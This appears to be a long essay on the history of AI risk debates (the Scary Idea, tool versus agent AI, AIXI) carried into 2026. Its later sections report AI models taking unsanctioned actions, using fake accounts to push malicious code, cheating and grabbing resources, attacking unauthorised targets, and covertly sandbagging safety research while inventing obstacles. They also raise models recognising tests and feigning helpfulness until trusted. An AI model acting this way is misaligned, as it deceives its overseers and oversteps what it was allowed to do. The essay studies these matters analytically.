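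Both sides agreed that safety is hard to define. Karnofsky also doubted that a checked proof would make an AI safe, and in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that critics had misunderstood the purpose of the proofs. He argued that proving an AI's goals stay stable when it modifies itself shows only that the AI might work, not that it is safe. In his view, most of the burden lies on "proving the right thing", and the vast majority of goals that look sensible at first would kill everyone even if they were proven stable. He suspected that Goertzel had invented the caricature in which the institute used mathematical proof to escape life's uncertainty.

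In the same passage Yudkowsky wrote that if you try to get by with no proofs at all, "doom is guaranteed", which is the strongest form of the Scary Idea. The institute supported this claim with the calculation about a million code changes, which assumes that one bad change is fatal. Goertzel, however, expected people to notice mistakes in early systems and learn from them. Yudkowsky seems to have seen that the chance to learn from mistakes was what mattered. He said that he would be pretty relaxed about the outcome if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem with human-level intelligence and "no penalty for guessing wrong".

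### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

The institute had still not replied formally to Goertzel's post by March 2012. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange of letters begun that January, Goertzel said that Michael Anissimov, a long-time staff member at the institute, had promised him a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea and never delivered it. He asked the institute to defend the idea properly, give it up, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was commonly held at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the arguments.

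Goertzel thanked Muehlhauser for this concession. Muehlhauser had recently written a paper with Salamon and pointed Goertzel to it, but Goertzel found it too mild to disagree with much. They wrote only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could" destroy everything people value, and Goertzel said that the institute's people told him far more extreme things in conversation.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser spent much of the rest of their exchange on whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal. Goertzel's example was an AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser said that the goal was stupid only by human standards, and that an AI with that goal would have no reason to give it up. Goertzel answered that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real minds probably run partly on other processes and may drift from some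 goals toward others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said the institute had none for its side either.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel said the thesis might be true, but "who cares" about what is possible in principle. His alternative, the "Interdependency Thesis," was that in the actual world a mind's level of intelligence makes some goals much more likely than others. He doubted, for instance, that a superintelligence would go on caring only about the digits of pi. One LessWrong reader replied that some humans already happily devote their lives to pi.

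Goertzel was right to ask about likelihood, because the Scary Idea is a claim about what will probably happen. But his thesis gives little reason to think catastrophe is unlikely. Even if clever minds do tend to abandon silly goals, they might replace them with more interesting ones that take no more account of people.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about Omohundro's drives. Bostrom had argued that some means, such as acquiring resources, help with a "wide range" of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel thought this followed only if something like natural selection produced the agents. Muehlhauser said no such selection was necessary, because any system that makes plans can work out that resources are useful.

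In his closing letter, Goertzel said that the intuitions on both sides were much stronger than the arguments. His own intuition was that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully defend only the claim that it "might". He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's requires either a watertight argument or a lot of hysteria. That describes politics fairly well, but it doesn't settle where the burden of proof should lie when a project might kill people who never agreed to it.

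### Goertzel on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued for the strong claim at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Goertzel replied within weeks in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, which he said reached largely the same conclusion as his 2010 post. In 2010 he had named Bostrom as someone who knew the institute's ideas well and didn't accept the Scary Idea. In the 2025 reply, he wrote that every idea in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writings.

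He offered new evidence that intelligence and values go together in practice: mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and developers can influence the behaviour of large language models through training. The animal comparison is poor evidence about machines, because mammals evolved to care for their young and an AI has no such history. The language models are better evidence, because they show that training can give a system something like decent values, though they don't show how reliably it does so or whether those values would survive in a much more capable system.

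Goertzel doesn't think that scaled-up language models will become AGI, and he is building a different system, Hyperon, partly because he wants one more capable of moral reflection. His view is closer to the book's than its title suggests, because the book's claim covers only a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas. Goertzel also distrusts systems trained to pursue narrow rewards. But he thinks the remedy is better designs, developed openly by many people, and he fears that alarm about AGI will put a small elite or the least scrupulous developers in control.

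### Building AI and studying it

As an alternative to proof, Goertzel proposed in 2010 that researchers build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Scientists would develop a solid theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and stop dangerous technologies. Muehlhauser liked the idea of using a nanny to gain time but suspected that building one would require working out how to keep an AI's goals stable.

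AI companies now build and study systems in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown to the company, based on experience with earlier models, training it had deliberately made adversarial, and tests of the current models. It also warned that models might realise they were being tested more often than it believed. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's overall rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low".

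Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

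This gives Goertzel only limited support. People have built and studied several generations of capable AI without a proof of safety, and no catastrophe followed, so building AI without one is not always fatal. But nobody in the debate expected a weak AI to destroy the world, and a safety case that depends on models being weak becomes less convincing as they improve.

Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models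 behaved better, but Anthropic and the British testers disagree about whether training had improved them or they had recognised the test.

Goertzel's robot butlers pose the same difficulty if they can tell when someone is studying them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only show that the models learned during training to game the tests.

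*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) also gives new evidence on whether AIs will seek resources. It describes groups of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated that summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This looks like what Muehlhauser expected. It doesn't quite refute Goertzel, because developers train such agents by reinforcing whatever behaviour scores well, which is a kind of selection. But if ordinary training is the kind of selection he had in mind, his objection isn't very reassuring.

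Findings like these have begun to affect decisions. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety after a run of incidents in 2026. But Goertzel wanted humanity to have a solid theory to guide its next steps before anyone built an AI capable of a hard takeoff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Humanity may have to choose its next steps before it has the theory Goertzel wanted.

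## Holden Karnofsky in 2012: should AI be a tool instead of an agent?

Readers kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Other GiveWell staff agreed with that conclusion, but he said the arguments were his alone.

Karnofsky thought that preventing human extinction was a promising cause for philanthropy. People had often questioned whether AGI would come soon, how powerful it would be, and whether it would bother to attack humans. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been the only doubts, but he had three others.

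### Three objections

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superintelligent AI, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the institute's formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly. He thought that if the institute then switched the AI on, there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the outcome would be as bad as one caused by an Unfriendly AI.

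The formal goal might still fail to express what the programmers meant, or it might express it exactly and lead to a catastrophe they hadn't foreseen. Even if the goal was fine, the AI's model of the world might have a flaw that showed up only after the AI had changed a great deal. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and nobody could have tested this one. He quoted the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still make mistakes in their security proofs and in the definitions of security behind them. A reader of *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gave the example of an attacker who recovers the secret key, despite a sound proof, by timing how long a real chip takes to do the calculation.

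Yudkowsky was glad that Karnofsky appreciated the difficulty, but asked how he could know in advance that all those careful people would miss something. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so. The question was fair, since Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for his estimate. But the institute itself held that one mistake could be fatal, so a team with only one attempt would have to avoid every mistake, even if the number of possible mistakes was finite.

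Karnofsky next objected that the institute had ignored a safer way to build AI, as a tool that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them.

He also thought the institute's scenario needed too many things to happen together. It seemed to require a sudden jump to AGI. Before any such jump, specialised AIs might make people much better at preparing for AGI, or change the world so much that earlier theory would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. And if the jump did come, making an AI intelligent and making it friendly might be the same job. As far as he knew, programmers could judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only by how helpful it was. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant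 or unimportant.

The two estimates are compatible. He thought that the institute's ideas would probably never matter, but that if someone did use them to launch a "Friendly" superintelligence, the result would probably be terrible. So far he seems to have been wrong about the distinction. Few developers use the word "Friendly" now, but AI companies test their models for misalignment, which is much the same idea.

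Karnofsky also had a low opinion of the institute as an organisation. He wrote that it had few impressive endorsements, avoided objective tests of its abilities, and spent much of its time on things other than AI or theory. Its staff and supporters seemed to him to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. In 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080, it had lost $118,803 to theft. Some supporters told him that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny, but he rejected this reasoning and noted that Yudkowsky did too.

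### Tools, agents and oracles

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and nothing in the software's design would lead it to trick the driver into taking that route.

He described tools and agents as programs that share their first step:

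- **Tool:** (1) calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the existing data D; (2) show the user what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well.
- **Agent:** (1) calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given the existing data D; (2) carry out A.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software, and that tools should therefore be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He complained that the institute assumed otherwise. When he asked for an argument, people referred him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

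The institute had discussed oracle AI, which is limited to answering questions, but Karnofsky said his tool was a different idea. In one version, an oracle is an Unfriendly agent that people lock in a box and hope to control. In another, its designers give it a utility function that makes it want to answer helpfully, which is probably as hard as making it Friendly. Karnofsky's tool wouldn't want anything, so although it might misunderstand a question, he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

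Karnofsky answered several objections by arguing that a tool could help improve itself for a fixed number of rounds, after which the process would stop and produce a better tool, and that it could recommend collecting more data if it needed some. The hardest objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

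Karnofsky didn't propose using only tools forever. A tool AGI could help people work out how to build a safe agent, and let them test possible goals before giving any of them to an AI that could act.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In an earlier discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that predicted and scored the outcome of every possible action, then reported the action with the highest score. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* begins its technical criticism with this loop. Yudkowsky wrote that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that nobody could check every option for harder problems. It took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. People managed this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new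 algorithms. A tool that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code, so its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on what its users asked for.

Users couldn't check a tool's answers either. The full explanation of why Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, you may have to trust its prediction of how the protein folds.

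If the AI is required to give explanations that people can understand, it has to predict how a person will react to each possible explanation and choose among them. Yudkowsky took an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that there is no cure and that death is certain and near. The AI has only given information, but it chose this answer because it predicted that the patient would respond by committing suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

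This doesn't quite refute Karnofsky, because the second step of his tool was supposed to use a fixed method of display, without maximising anything. The example applies only if a fixed display isn't good enough. A fixed display works for a driving route because the user already understands roads. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger for a plan that no human could have thought of, because somebody or something has to decide which of its many consequences to mention.

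Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, and factory robots don't display suggestions for human workers to carry out. Programmers keep a person involved when the person's advice is worth the delay, which it often isn't. He added that the institute's expertise would also be useful for a tool, since somebody would have to work out what the tool's mathematics would actually do.

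### Printing AIXI's plan

Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more precise proposal that used AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers all the programs that could have produced its observations and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but Karnofsky imagined that somebody had found a good approximation.

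Programmers would have a tool AI calculate its best policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and print the policy in readable form. They could ask about the policy's likely effects, change the goal if they saw anything dangerous, and carry out the policy themselves once it looked safe. They would automate the process only after many good results. Karnofsky thought this would be safer and faster than developing a theory of Friendliness before anyone had built an AGI.

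Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals are defined over its sense data, such as the signal from its reward channel, and not over the outside world. Programmers could make it maximise any pattern in its inputs, but they had no way to give it goals about what caused those inputs. He said nobody knew how to fix this even for a toy universe. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He asked how, given unlimited computing power, one would specify an AI whose goal was to make gliders, a kind of moving pattern in the grid, without telling it in advance what its universe was made of.

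Printing the policy would be no easier, because AIXI's predictions combine a vast number of programs, each of which may represent the world in its own way, and its plans are just output signals. An AI asked for a plan's effects would also have to pick out the ones people care about. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that offers to free up a lot of computer storage but doesn't mention that it will do so by deleting everyone's music.

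Karnofsky said he was using AIXI only to make the discussion precise. He pointed out that Google Maps also has limited inputs and calculates in ways he couldn't follow, yet its makers had given it a useful interface. Yudkowsky thought reasoning by analogy was unproductive, since everyone has a favourite analogy. His counterexample was the entry that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, by blending 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected the entry's makers had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film. He asked for detailed cases where building software as a tool had failed and something like advance proof had been necessary. Another reader suggested cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation code.

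Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about AIXI, but AIXI is unusually hard to inspect. He hoped to keep parts of a Friendly AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that this might be 30 per cent of the total difficulty. So he and Karnofsky agreed that people should be able to inspect an AI's reasoning, but disagreed about how likely this was without special effort.

### Muehlhauser's case without a hard takeoff

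Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's post and told him that its complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. He put the complaint about tools in the second group. In his own reply that July, he also conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality.

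Muehlhauser conceded less on the main objections. The institute had always said that Friendly AI was extremely hard, so he thought Karnofsky's estimate of a 90 per cent chance of disaster counted against it only if there was something safer to build. The objection therefore depended on tool AI, and he thought Yudkowsky had answered that argument. He added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

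Karnofsky disagreed. He argued that even if tools weren't safe, there might be safer approaches that nobody had thought of yet, including some that future AI would make possible. He thought the institute was promoting one particular approach, and a dangerous one. Muehlhauser said they were talking past each other, because the institute wanted a team of experts who could compare approaches and had not committed to any single design.

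To show that the case for such a team didn't need a hard takeoff, Muehlhauser gave a simpler argument:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them easily.
2. Machines won't necessarily do what we like. It is hard to make an autonomous AI do exactly what people want, and there are strong economic incentives to turn tools into agents.
3. Research and coordination can improve the odds.
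4. We should start now, because the work may take a long time and the change could come quickly.

The change could be quick even if AIs never improved themselves. Muehlhauser said that, given a glut of hardware, the world could go from one autonomous AI to 10 billion as fast as people could copy the program.

This is a much better argument for working on AI risk than the institute's original one because it needs fewer assumptions, but it is a weaker argument for funding the institute, since many other organisations could do the work. Karnofsky similarly argued in his rejoinder that the broader the institute's mission was, the more impressive it had to be as an organisation, because donors would have fewer specific results to judge it by.

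### Why people turn tools into agents

*Tools want to become agents*, a short 2014 LessWrong post, describes how a tool AI might recommend that it be turned into an agent. Suppose a user asks for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI, which may be more capable than anything else the user has, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a longer case, partly economic, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argued that people want to be at their destination, not just to have excellent directions. Human review also limits speed. If it takes up a share h of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. As AI improves,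 the supervisor may also stop adding accuracy. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think should learn more than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent can always decline to act and just answer the question, so with enough experience the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This argument is less convincing than the economic one, because language models learned much of what they know by predicting text that people had already written, which requires no action. But that isn't very reassuring about tools, since Gwern noted that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after learning only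 to predict text.

Researchers at RAND have since tried to estimate the economic incentive to build agents instead of tools. In their model, the economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster between 2025 and 2045 if AI agents are allowed than if AI is limited to tools. They assumed that developers would solve agents' safety problems, so the figure doesn't account for the risks of agents.

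### Karnofsky changes his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, and he had made AI risk one of its priorities. He called it an "outstanding philanthropic opportunity" in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That September Karnofsky (2016) summarised how his views had changed in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and he gave the details in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

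Karnofsky later changed his mind, mainly because of how AI researchers responded to the institute's concerns rather than because of Yudkowsky's reply. In 2012 he had assumed that if few experts endorsed the institute's arguments, the experts must have good counterarguments, and his best guess was that these involved the difference between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he got the impression that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014 with a message much like the institute's. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and he saw no AI researcher answer it with anything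 like his own argument about tools.

He also changed his mind about the technology. Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Reinforcement learning and deep learning also made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. He had known in 2012 that agents might be easier to build and that systems might be this hard to understand, but had thought both unlikely. He still didn't rule out tools, and he warned that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones.

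His opinion of the institute, by then called MIRI, changed less. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Reviewers had examined five of its recent results, and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. This fits Karnofsky's 2012 prediction that the institute's theory would most likely prove irrelevant.

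Open Philanthropy's grants grew anyway. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of one result. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of the technical advice it had received, but it now thought the research more likely to prove extremely valuable. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500, and MIRI (2020) announced a further $7,703,750, its largest grant up to then. The four grants total about $14.6 million.

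### Tools and agents in 2026

The first widely used language models mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had expected. Developers then connected them to web browsers, programming tools and other software so that they could act. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) advertises a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and organises calendars. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of real freelance projects, in October 2025, the best AI agent could complete 2.5 per cent of the projects at least as well as a human professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent on the benchmark.

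Karnofsky was therefore wrong to expect that AIs would be tools by default. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons for the shift to agents: companies want agents because customers do, and training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Neither reason shows that tools would have been just as dangerous. Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer hasn't been properly tested, because the leading companies went on to build agents.

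He was also too quick to assume that anyone racing to build agents would ignore safety work. An agent that oversteps its instructions is a worse product, so companies have a commercial reason to correct it. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their permitted scope when a task is very difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, attacked unauthorised targets in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

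But the same model failed in a way that matters more for Karnofsky's plan to have AI help with Friendliness. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they presented it as research on making AI more capable. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this. In 2012 Karnofsky had expected an AI's help with safety to come "without any reason to fear being purposefully misled". He was talking about tools, and GPT-6 Astra was working as an agent, but the result still bears on his plan because the AIs that safety researchers now have are agents.

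Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. His wife is a co-founder and its president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that if humanity stays as reckless as it is, the odds of things going well are roughly even. He still hopes that AIs of about human ability will do a great deal of safety research before anyone builds a superintelligence. But he now worries about deception that no test would reveal. He said an AI that wanted to take over might do best to be as helpful and honest as possible until people had put it in charge of nearly everything.
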